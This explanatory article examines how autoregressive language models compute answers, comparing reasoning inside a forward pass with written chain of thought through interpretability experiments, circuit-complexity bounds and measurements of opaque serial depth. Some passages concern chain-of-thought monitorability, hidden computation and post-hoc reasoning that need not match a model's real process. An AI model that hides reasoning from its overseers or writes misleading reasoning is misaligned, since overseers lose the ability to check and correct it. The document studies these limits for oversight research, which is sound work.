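# Reasoning before answering in autoregressive language models

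## How a language model produces an answer one token at a time

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. The network does a fixed amount of computation for each piece, so it is not obvious how the model solves hard problems. It might work out the answer before writing the first word, or it might be able to reason only by writing its reasoning down. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer or merely accompanies it.

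### From a question to the first word

When someone types "What is the capital of France?", software splits the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, or single characters such as a digit or a comma. The model reads and writes only tokens. Nearly all current models process them with a transformer, a network design from 2017.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block brings information to each position only from that position and earlier ones, in proportions that the model computes for each input. The feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds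 its output to the vector already at that position. If x is the vector at some position, a layer computes x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions), and then x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′).

These vectors, one for each layer and position, are the model's activations. Anything the model works out without writing it has to exist there.

At the top of the stack, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It uses the last position because only that position can draw on the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. "Paris" should get a high probability. Software then picks one token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random, weighted by the probabilities. The run from the input at the bottom to one new token at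 the top is called a forward pass.

The software now appends "Paris" to the input and runs the model again to get the token after it. The loop ends when the model produces a special end token or hits a length limit. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review for mathematics educators, adds that asking a model "How did you solve this?" only starts another round of the same loop. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the procedure in one line:

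Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here Sₖ is the text after k rounds, M is the model, and ⊕ means "append". The formula has no step that adds computation per token when a question is harder. A longer input adds a little computing capacity, but the amount does not depend on what the tokens mean.

### The routes information can take

The model's computation can be pictured as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers stacked from bottom to top. Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers, and attention carries it right to later positions, but it never moves down. If layer 30 computes something at the fifth token, layer 10 at the sixth token cannot use it, because layer 10 takes its input only from layer 9.

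One way down remains. The top of the stack yields a token, and that token enters the next pass at the bottom. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue from this that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps in a transformer must pass through written text at some point. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the argument into a measurement. The quantity at stake is serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computing steps in which each needs the result of the one before. A longer question gives the model more positions to compute on side by side, but it adds no layers. (Looped transformers, which run some layers several times for each token, loosen the constraint.)

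Within a single pass, information cannot move from later layers back to earlier ones, and this can make a model fail at questions that require two facts in sequence. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested models of 32 to 80 layers on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to find John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. When the researchers could read the names from the activations of the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, Lennon first appeared at the word "Imagine" around layer 8 on average, and Ono at the last position around layer 17. The models failed on some prompts even though they could supply both facts separately. The researchers suspected that the first fact had appeared only after the layers that could have looked up the second, so they copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the pass continue.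 For up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This count is generous because one working pair of layers out of many was enough, but it suggests that the models often found the first fact too late to use it.

A written token can carry much less information than the model's activations. One of the example models in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a single token carries at most about 17 bits. The model chooses that token using a vector of 2,048 numbers.

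Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while solving a problem at a whiteboard, and who can add one word to the board each time. The analogy is accurate about what survives between rounds, but it understates what the model can use from earlier positions. In practice, software stores part of the activations from earlier tokens (the "KV cache") so that the model does not have to recompute them. Levy and colleagues correctly note that the cache contains nothing the model could not rebuild from the tokens. Still, each new pass can draw on the results of the processing at every earlier position as well as on the words themselves. In the analogy, the person would get back, along with each word, some of the thinking that went on when it was written.

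### One sum, answered at once and in steps

Take (14 + 9 − 5) × 2. The intermediate results are 23 and 18, and the answer is 36.

Suppose first that the model must answer immediately after the "=" sign. Neither 23 nor 18 ever appears as text, so if the model computes them, they exist only in its activations. It could compute 23 in a low layer at the position of the 9, which can already draw on the 14 and the plus sign. It could then compute 18 a few layers higher at the position of the 5, leaving only the doubling for the "=" sign. Alternatively, it could bring information about all the numbers to the "=" sign and do the whole calculation there, one layer after another. Or it might take a shortcut that never represents 23 as a separate quantity.

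For simple sums, the evidence suggests that the model does the arithmetic at the "=" sign, the last position in the prompt. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta that gets sums of the form A + B + C right 99.4% of the time with no written steps. For roughly the first half of the layers, they blocked positions from exchanging information about the particular numbers. They then let the last position collect that information during just two layers, and cut it off from the other positions for the remaining layers. The restricted model still got 99.5% of the sums that the intact model gets right. Work at the last position is therefore enough, and the researchers take this as evidence that the model does not store A + B at the position of B. The intact model might still do some early work that it doesn't need.

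It is less clear whether a separate 23 exists. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) translated the activations at each layer of a smaller Llama model into vocabulary scores while the model solved problems like 2 + 3 * 3. The unwritten intermediate result, here 9, appeared in 63.6% of the problems the model got right, always in layers 16 to 27. In the rest, it may have been absent or present in a form this method misses.

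Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, carries a finished sub-answer forward when it answers two-step problems directly. Merin took the five positions between the end of the sub-answer's equation and the token before the answer, and replaced their activations, at every layer, with those from a different problem. If the sub-answer were passing through those positions on its own, the final answer should have changed to match. It did so in 0.2 to 0.3% of cases, compared with 88 to 90% when Merin replaced the activations at one of the original numbers. In this model, then, those positions do not hold a finished sub-answer. Merin also gives a reason to be careful with probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. Every input token that Merin varied left a trace at the end of the prompt,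 so a probe that appears to find 23 there may be detecting the inputs 14 and 9 instead.

Suppose the model now writes out its steps: "14 + 9 = 23. 23 − 5 = 18. 18 × 2 = 36." The pass that produces 23 has only one addition to do. The result, first held in the activations, then becomes an ordinary token in the text. Every later pass can use that token from the lowest layer up, so the full stack of layers is available for the subtraction. The same is true of 18 and the multiplication.

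Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, observed this in problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Before Qwen2.5-7B began its written steps, the best probe could read B correctly about half the time and A only 18% of the time. Once the steps were under way, probes could read each value correctly at least 97% of the time. Eight other models showed the same pattern.

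The written steps leave out much of the model's computation. They show that 14 + 9 is 23 but not how the model added the numbers. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from the mathematics of counting that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that generates the sequence needs each number to compute the next, but nobody could tell for certain from the list what method the program used.

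### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought (CoT) is the series of reasoning steps a model writes as text before its final answer; a no-CoT answer has no such steps before it. Researchers first obtained chains of thought by prompting, either with a few worked examples or with an instruction such as "let's think step by step". In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain that these steps help because each written token can serve as a kind of memory that the next pass builds on. They also prove that a transformer with enough written steps can solve some problems that, on standard assumptions, it cannot solve in general without them.

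Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to well-rewarded final answers, until the model writes a long chain of thought by default. Korbak and colleagues observe that this training shapes the chain much as it shapes activations, because nobody grades the steps directly and they change only through their effect on the answer. The text stays mostly readable because the model first learned to write from human text.

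Users often do not see the model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies offer for overseeing their models, OpenAI shows summaries of the reasoning and a count of the reasoning tokens. Anthropic offers a mode in which the model decides for each request whether and how much to reason, under an effort setting the customer controls.

### Three places for reasoning, and three questions

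A model can reason in the forward pass that produces the answer, at earlier positions such as those of the question, or in text it writes before answering. Hidden computation, or latent reasoning, is computation in the activations that never becomes text. It can occur at any position, including within a written chain of thought.

Earlier positions are the hardest of the three to picture, because a pass at the word "Imagine" is immediately used to predict the next word. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two ways such a pass could still help a later one. It might compute something useless for its own prediction because a later pass will need it ("pre-caching"), or what it computes for its own prediction might also happen to be useful later ("breadcrumbs"). To tell these apart, they trained some models so that no pass got credit for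 helping a later one. On an artificial task that required advance preparation, the error of these models was at best 23% below that of a program that always outputs zero, while ordinary models learned to prepare and got more than 90% below it. On real text, the restriction made the small GPT-2 only slightly worse, which suggests breadcrumbs, but the loss grew with model size. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours breadcrumbs as the explanation for Google's Gemma 2. All of these models are small by current standards, so the growth with size may be the more important result.

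Knowing where reasoning can happen does not settle what a given model did on a given problem. Three questions need separate answers:

- How much can the model compute before it writes?
- Does the written reasoning do the work?
- When does the answer become fixed?

A model that can solve (14 + 9 − 5) × 2 in a single pass may settle on 36 before writing three correct lines of working. Those lines are post-hoc reasoning, written after the answer has in effect been decided, and deleting them would not change it. Another model with the same ability might still rely on the lines once they are written, so that if its 23 is changed to 24, it goes on to write 19 and then 38. The written steps affect the answer only in the second model. On a problem far too long for a single pass, a model might also settle on a wrong guess immediately and then write steps that lead to it, so an early answer does not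 prove that the model could solve the problem without writing.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models could commit to an answer before writing any reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B seems to rely more on its written steps. Merin tested it on problems of the type Kudo and colleagues used, choosing ones it had answered correctly without writing any steps. Yet when Kudo and colleagues had it write steps, the sub-answers became reliably readable only while it was writing. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the final answer depends on the written chain, but they leave open whether something in the model's state before the chain began had already determined what the chain would say.

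## What theory says about computing without written steps

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, gives a partial answer to how much a model can compute before it writes. Its results describe how the computation needed grows as the question gets longer. A longer question adds no layers to the model, so if a problem needs a chain of dependent steps that grows with the question, a model that answers at once must fail on some long enough questions. It is hard to tell which problems need such a chain, because a clever method can sometimes do in parallel what seems to require steps in sequence.

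### Following a ball under five cups

Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps two cups at a time, n times in all, and the model has to work out from the list of swaps where the ball ends up. For n = 8, the list might be 1–2, 2–3, 1–4, 3–5, 2–5, 1–3, 4–5, 2–4, where the numbers are positions in the row.

The obvious method is to follow the ball. Its positions after successive swaps are 2, 3, 3, 5, 2, 2, 2 and 4. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so n swaps take n steps. A model with a chain of thought can write the position after every swap, so each forward pass has to handle only one swap.

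A faster method merges neighbouring swaps before anyone knows where the ball is. It has to keep track of all five cups, since the ball could be under any of them when the later swaps begin. Swaps 1–2 and 2–3 together move the cup at position 1 to position 3, the cup at 2 to 1 and the cup at 3 to 2, and leave the other two alone. Listing the destinations of cups 1 to 5 in order gives 31245. A parallel machine can merge all four pairs at the same time, then merge the results in pairs again:

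| Round | Merged rearrangements |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31245, 42513, 35142, 14352 |
| 2 | 54213, 32154 |
| 3 | 45231 |

The first digit of the last entry is 4, so the cup that began at position 1 ends at position 4. In general, n swaps take log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so eight swaps take three rounds, 1,024 take ten, and a million take twenty.

A bigger lookup table reduces the number of rounds further. There are only ten possible swaps, so a table of the results of k swaps in a row has 10ᵏ entries. If k grows in proportion to log n, the table's size stays within a fixed power of n, and each round can merge about log n swaps instead of two. The number of rounds drops to roughly log n / log log n, which still grows with n. Nobody knows a method of reasonable size whose number of rounds stays fixed for every n.

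With two cups the problem is much easier because only the number of swaps matters. If it is odd, the ball has changed places. Three and four cups also have shortcuts, but they are more complicated. Five is the smallest number of cups whose rearrangements form a non-solvable group, and no similar shortcut is known for such groups.

### Circuits and their classes

Theorists describe parallel methods as circuits. A circuit consists of simple gates connected without loops, with the input bits at one end and the answer at the other. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on one another's outputs can work at the same time, so depth measures how long a computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a method that handles inputs of every length is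 a family of circuits, one for each length n.

Complexity classes group problems by the resources that suffice to solve them. In the table, "polynomial" means at most some fixed power of n.

| Class | What it allows | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth and polynomial size, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Does a certain symbol occur in the list? |
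| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 | Two cups |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n and polynomial size, with gates that take at most two inputs | Five cups |
| L | An ordinary step-by-step computer with working memory proportional to log n | Following a chain of pointers to its end |
| P | An ordinary step-by-step computer with polynomial time | Working out the output of any given circuit |

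Each class contains the ones above it. Theorists have known since the 1980s that AC0 is smaller than TC0, because circuits of fixed depth without majority gates cannot compute a majority. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey from August, lists as open whether even P equals TC0. So nobody had then shown that TC0 is smaller than NC1 either, although most theorists believe it is.

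The cup problem is NC1-complete, so a fixed-depth solution to it would yield one for every problem in NC1. If TC0 = NC1, some family of fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits handles five cups for every n. Otherwise, every such family gives a wrong answer for some long enough list of swaps.

This condition may be proved soon. Proving it requires a lower bound, a proof that no method can solve some problem with less than a certain amount of computation, and AI systems have begun to produce these. In a November blog post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) describes proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and an OpenAI lower bound on the computation needed to multiply matrices. Aaronson now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted eight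 days later, disagrees that AI will settle that problem soon. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1.

### What a single forward pass can do

A transformer that answers at once stays within TC0 under two assumptions, one about its attention and one about its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known bounds:

- If each attention step can read only the single best-matching position ("unique hard attention"), the model stays within AC0 at any precision.
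- If attention can average over several positions, as the softmax attention of real models does, and precision is constant, the model also stays within AC0.
- If attention can average and precision grows in proportion to log n, the model stays within TC0.

The proofs replace each part of the network with a small circuit that computes the same function. One layer becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and so does a fixed number of layers. The circuits use majority gates because attention averages up to n numbers, and averaging is a form of counting. The argument holds for any weights, so it applies however the model is trained.

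Precision has to grow with the input because a model needs about log₂ n bits just to tell n positions apart, or 15 bits for 32,768 tokens. With a constant number of bits, an attention weight of 1/n eventually rounds to zero, and the model can no longer attend evenly to a long text. The TC0 bound would not hold with unlimited precision, but no real computer has that.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend the constant-precision assumption by noting that developers normally run models with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Under that assumption, even the two-cup problem is too hard for large enough n, because no AC0 circuit family can compute whether a count is odd or even. In their experiments, however, a one-layer transformer could do that task. These results are compatible because the experiments used inputs of limited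 length, while the theorem concerns what happens as length grows without bound.

The TC0 bound is also close to the best possible. If the activation vectors may grow to polynomial length, transformers with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0, a large class that includes multiplying long numbers and sorting long lists.

### What written steps add

How much a chain of thought helps depends on how fast its length grows with the length of the question. The results in the table assume a transformer whose attention can average over positions and whose numerical precision grows logarithmically with input length.

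| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Five cups and every other task for a machine with a fixed number of states, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can |

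Merrill and Sabharwal originally showed that the problems solvable with logarithmic chains are in L. This left room for a small gain over no chain, though they could not name a problem where such a chain would help. Later work ruled out that gain, and *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a short proof. There are only polynomially many possible chains of c·log n tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a circuit can contain a separate branch for each one. Each branch checks that every token in its chain is the one the model would have written. Exactly one branch passes, and its answer is the model's answer. The branches run in parallel, so the whole circuit is only two gates deeper than the circuit for a single check.

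With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and log₂ n written steps, the number of possible chains is polynomial in n but very large, at about n¹⁷. For n = 1,000, that means about ten steps and more than 10⁵¹ possible chains. The proof shows that a short chain does not change how a transformer's power grows with n, but ten written tokens could still be very useful to an actual model.

For longer chains, Merrill and Sabharwal show that t written steps can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving one cell at a time. Each token records one move of the machine. The difficult part is finding the symbol currently under the machine's head, because the model doesn't store the tape. It has to add up all past moves to get the head's position, find the last time the head was there, and read what the machine wrote then.

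Attention computes averages rather than sums, which makes it awkward to track the tape head's position, the sum of its moves. If the head is at cell 3 after ten steps, its average move is 3/10, but if it was there after six steps, the average was 3/6. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, an operation in real transformers that rescales vectors. For a sum x, the model can obtain x/i and 1/i at step i and form the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i). Rescaling this vector to length one removes i, so both visits to cell 3 give the same vector. Two such vectors have an inner product of 1 only if the cells match, which lets attention find an earlier step when the head was at the same cell.

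The construction assumes an idealised transformer in which attention weights its chosen positions exactly equally, no position attends to itself, and the model can normalise a selected part of a vector. Under these assumptions, chains of length n are enough to simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. The cup problem can be solved by such a machine, with the ball's five positions as states. Chains of length n² are enough to decide whether one point in a network of one-way links can reach another, which fixed-depth transformers probably cannot do without a chain. With chains of polynomial length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. This was the first exact match between a kind of transformer and a standard complexity class.

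Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They prove that a transformer with constant precision and T written steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. Roughly, the chain records the value of each gate in turn, so later gates can read their inputs from the text. The circuit can be deep because each pass has to do only a small part of the computation. The vectors in this construction grow in proportion to log n, so the theorem uses wider models for longer inputs, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use one model for all lengths.

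Feng and colleagues proved in 2023 that transformers can use a chain of thought to solve a problem in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Transformers probably cannot solve it without one, though this again depends on an unproved belief about complexity classes.

For tracking five cups through n swaps, a chain of thought proportional to log n is too short if TC0 ≠ NC1, and one token per swap is enough. In principle, about n / log n tokens would also be enough, because a single pass can combine log n swaps using a lookup table. The number of written steps therefore need not match the number a person would take.

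For harder problems, Merrill and Sabharwal's results imply a minimum number of written steps. An ordinary computer can simulate t written steps of a transformer on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² time, because each new token attends to all earlier ones. A problem that needs n⁶ time therefore requires at least about n³ written steps. In 2025, Bavandpour and colleagues derived more specific minimums for a range of common algorithmic problems, but only for transformers with hard attention.

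### Padding the input with blank tokens

Blank tokens give a model more positions without any written reasoning, but they don't take it beyond TC0. Adding n³ blanks to an input of n tokens only makes the input polynomially longer, so the same bound applies.

Blanks can help within that limit, because each position in a transformer works like a processor with limited memory, and some fixed-depth methods need many more processors than the question has tokens. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal, and separately London and Kanade, proved that polynomially many blanks let fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision solve every problem in TC0. London and Kanade also showed that without blanks, models with constant precision and fairly short activation vectors cannot solve every problem even in the smaller class AC0.

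In the cups example, blank tokens could make room for larger lookup tables, but they would not add a round of merging, which would take another layer or a written intermediate result. Experiments with filler tokens can test whether trained models use such tokens at all.

### Measuring the depth of a particular model

"Fixed depth" describes how a model behaves as n grows, and it applies equally to a model with two layers and one with a thousand. To give each model a number, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined opaque serial depth, the greatest serial depth a model can reach without passing through something a person can read. In a standard language model the readable points are the tokens, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass at the longest input it accepts.

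To define it precisely, they take the function f that leads from one set of readable points to the next and set

Depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits of polynomial size that compute f, of the circuit's longest path.

The opaque serial depth is the largest such value anywhere in the model. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking their maximum, or applies a reasonably smooth function to one number. The limit on size excludes giant lookup tables, which could compute any function at low depth.

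Nobody can search through all possible circuits, but any circuit that does the job gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then sets negative results to zero. That makes 2 operations in sequence.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights, adds them up in pairs, which takes two rounds, and sets negative results to zero. That makes 4.
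- The output unit multiplies four values and adds them up in two rounds, which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding in pairs works the same way as merging the cup swaps in pairs, and is why logarithms appear in every formula for depth.

They apply the method to Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The 1B model, with about a billion parameters, has 26 layers. In 22 of them attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole text of T tokens and have a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ T. With 48 more operations for reading in tokens and choosing the next one, the total is

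4,370 + 8 log₂ T.

For a transformer with L layers and activation vectors of length D processing T tokens, the serial depth is O(L(log T + log D)), so it grows no faster than a constant times this expression. At its maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the 1B model has a bound of 4,490 serial operations. The 27B model has 62 layers and a bound of 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations to the 1B model's total, so a thousand blank tokens add almost no serial depth. Models that loop through their layers, or that pass vectors from step to step in place of tokens, can reach much greater depth.

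Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that takes seconds to calculate the bound, though its results are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, the program gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that such designs probably reduce depth. The comparison is weak evidence, because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48 and they evaluated it on much shorter texts.

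The definition leaves open what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from Redwood Research in November, propose a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. A point in the computation counts as readable if three conditions hold:

- The model began by learning to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
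- Its outputs at that point are still limited to the tokens it learned in this way.
- Nobody has altered the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data, for example as a code for its activations.

A chain of thought that turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning still counts as readable under this rule, so a low value does not mean that anyone can follow the chain. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation to get a measure that depends only on the model's design and the training plan.

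They also change the gates. Each one may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. Under these rules they bound Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, less than half the earlier figure. The model is the same, but each gate now does more work: two 16-bit numbers fit into one value, and several small operations can share a gate. For a standard transformer with vectors of length d and texts of length S, they give the approximation

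L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B this yields 1,976. Figures from the two definitions are not comparable, and only ratios within one definition mean much.

By their measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to double only every three to four years. Little information about closed models is public, but OpenAI's chief scientist has put the depth of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

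A model's depth can also be high because of operations that have nothing to do with reasoning. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a normalising procedure many times in every layer, which adds about 12,200 to its depth. Each run works on 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their definition of depth.

### How much the bounds rule out

The theorems cover problems of unlimited size, but real questions are short. Gemma 3 1B accepts at most 32,768 tokens, so even if every swap took only one token, merging in pairs would need 15 rounds, and the model has 26 layers. In a suitable design, layer k at each position would fetch the merged result from 2ᵏ⁻¹ positions earlier and combine it with its own, so the last position would hold the full rearrangement after 15 layers. The theory therefore does not rule out that this model could follow five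 cups through the longest list it can read, without writing any steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. They cite planning with uncertain outcomes, a problem that circuits with depth proportional to log n cannot solve in general if widely held conjectures are true. This is plausible for long plans, but the result does not rule out planning ten moves. The written solution to an ordinary exam problem also contains far fewer than thousands of dependent operations, so an upper bound of 1,954 or 4,490 such operations excludes very little of what people ask models to do.

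Impossibility results also concern the worst case, so a model that fails on some lists of swaps may still succeed on most of the lists it is given. For example, if the ball moves at most three times, the model can find the first swap that involves the ball's position, then the next one that involves its new position, and then the third. Three searches are enough no matter how many other swaps the list contains.

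Upper bounds on depth also do not show that a model uses that depth for reasoning. Of the 169 operations in one of Gemma's short-range layers, 124 come from logarithms, mostly for adding up long rows of numbers. A whole layer may contribute only one lookup to a chain of reasoning, in which case the 1B model would have about 26 steps rather than 4,490. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that practical networks are often far less efficient than the best possible circuit.

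Finally, the positive theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on large amounts of artificial data. The models needed only a few layers to combine rearrangements like those of the cups when they wrote out steps, but otherwise needed very many layers or failed altogether. Large language models learn from ordinary text, so their training does less to favor an efficient parallel method for any one puzzle. The models in *Hopping Too Late* failed on some questions that needed only two lookups, far below any limit the theorems impose.

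## Asking for the reasoning before or after the answer

The theoretical limits of a single forward pass are far above what trained models achieve in one, so only experiments can show how much writing out steps helps them. The simplest experiment gives a model the same questions with prompts that differ only in whether it writes reasoning, and whether the reasoning comes before or after the answer. Researchers have used this design since 2021, and the results depend heavily on the kind of question.

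### The first experiments

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad recorded that 9 + 7 makes 6, carry 1, and then that 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8, before the model gave the answer, 86. The training sums had up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add and also got some longer sums right. Models without one failed even at a billion parameters, the largest size tested.

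A much larger model, with 137 billion parameters, learned the format from four examples in its prompt, and its accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%. But written steps did not always help. After training on only 374 Python problems, the large model solved 10% of the test problems when it predicted a program's output directly, and 5% when it first traced the program line by line.

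In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that large models need no special training to benefit from reasoning before they answer. They put eight example problems in the prompt, each with a solution written in ordinary sentences. This raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems that take two to eight steps. On problems with a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without the written solutions. Most models below about 10 billion parameters did worse with the solutions in the prompt, because their own reasoning was fluent but made no sense.

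Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples from the prompt and added one sentence, "Let's think step by step". After the model wrote its reasoning, they gave it the question and the reasoning again, followed by a phrase for it to complete, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier set of multi-step arithmetic problems, but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on commonsense questions.

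One of their results shows that a difference in answer format can look like an effect of reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each need several facts, accuracy was 12.7% for direct answers and 54.8% with reasoning. But guessing would get about half of these questions right, so a score of 12.7% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. When the researchers ended both prompts with "The answer is", the direct answers scored 54.3% and the reasoned ones 52.3%.

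### Why the order matters

Let q be the question with its instructions, a the answer and r the written reasoning. The two orders give these probabilities for the whole response:

- Answer first: P(a | q) · P(r | q, a)
- Reasoning first: P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

When the answer comes first, r does not appear in the term for a. The model has already written the answer when it starts the explanation, so the explanation can justify or contradict the answer but cannot change it. Asking for an explanation might still change the answer, because the request is part of q.

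Wei's group used this fact to design a control. They rewrote the worked examples so that each gave its answer before its reasoning. The prompt still contained the same reasoning, so the examples should have remained useful if they only helped the model access relevant knowledge. In a second control, the examples gave only an equation before the answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, on GSM8K and three easier sets.

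| What the examples contain | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |

Reasoning after the answer was worth almost nothing. The contrast was sharper still when the model had to say whether a coin was heads up after a series of people had flipped it or left it alone. It got 99.6% right with the reasoning first and 50.2%, no better than chance, with the answer first. (In a further control, dots in place of the reasoning did no better than a direct answer.)

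The equation gave most of the benefit on two of the easier sets and none on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think that GSM8K questions are too hard to translate into an equation in one step. In their example, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of table tennis and 25% more in the second 20. LaMDA wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6". The equation takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points, which supports their explanation. By luck it still equals 9, the right answer, so the model also made an arithmetic mistake. When the model writes only an equation, it has to do all of the arithmetic without writing further steps, which may also explain some of the failures.

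An instruction to answer first can also cancel the effect of an instruction to reason. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a structured reasoning prompt called STAR stopped working when other instructions made the model put its conclusion first.

None of this applies to diffusion language models, which start with every position blank and can fill the positions in any order. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests these models with a prompt that requires the answer above the reasoning, since the order on the page need not be the order in which the model reasons. But according to *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), a diffusion model may also fill in an answer at the bottom before the reasoning above it, which reduces its accuracy.

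### Which questions benefit

By 2024 many developers used chain of thought for nearly everything. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with written reasoning and 56.1% without.

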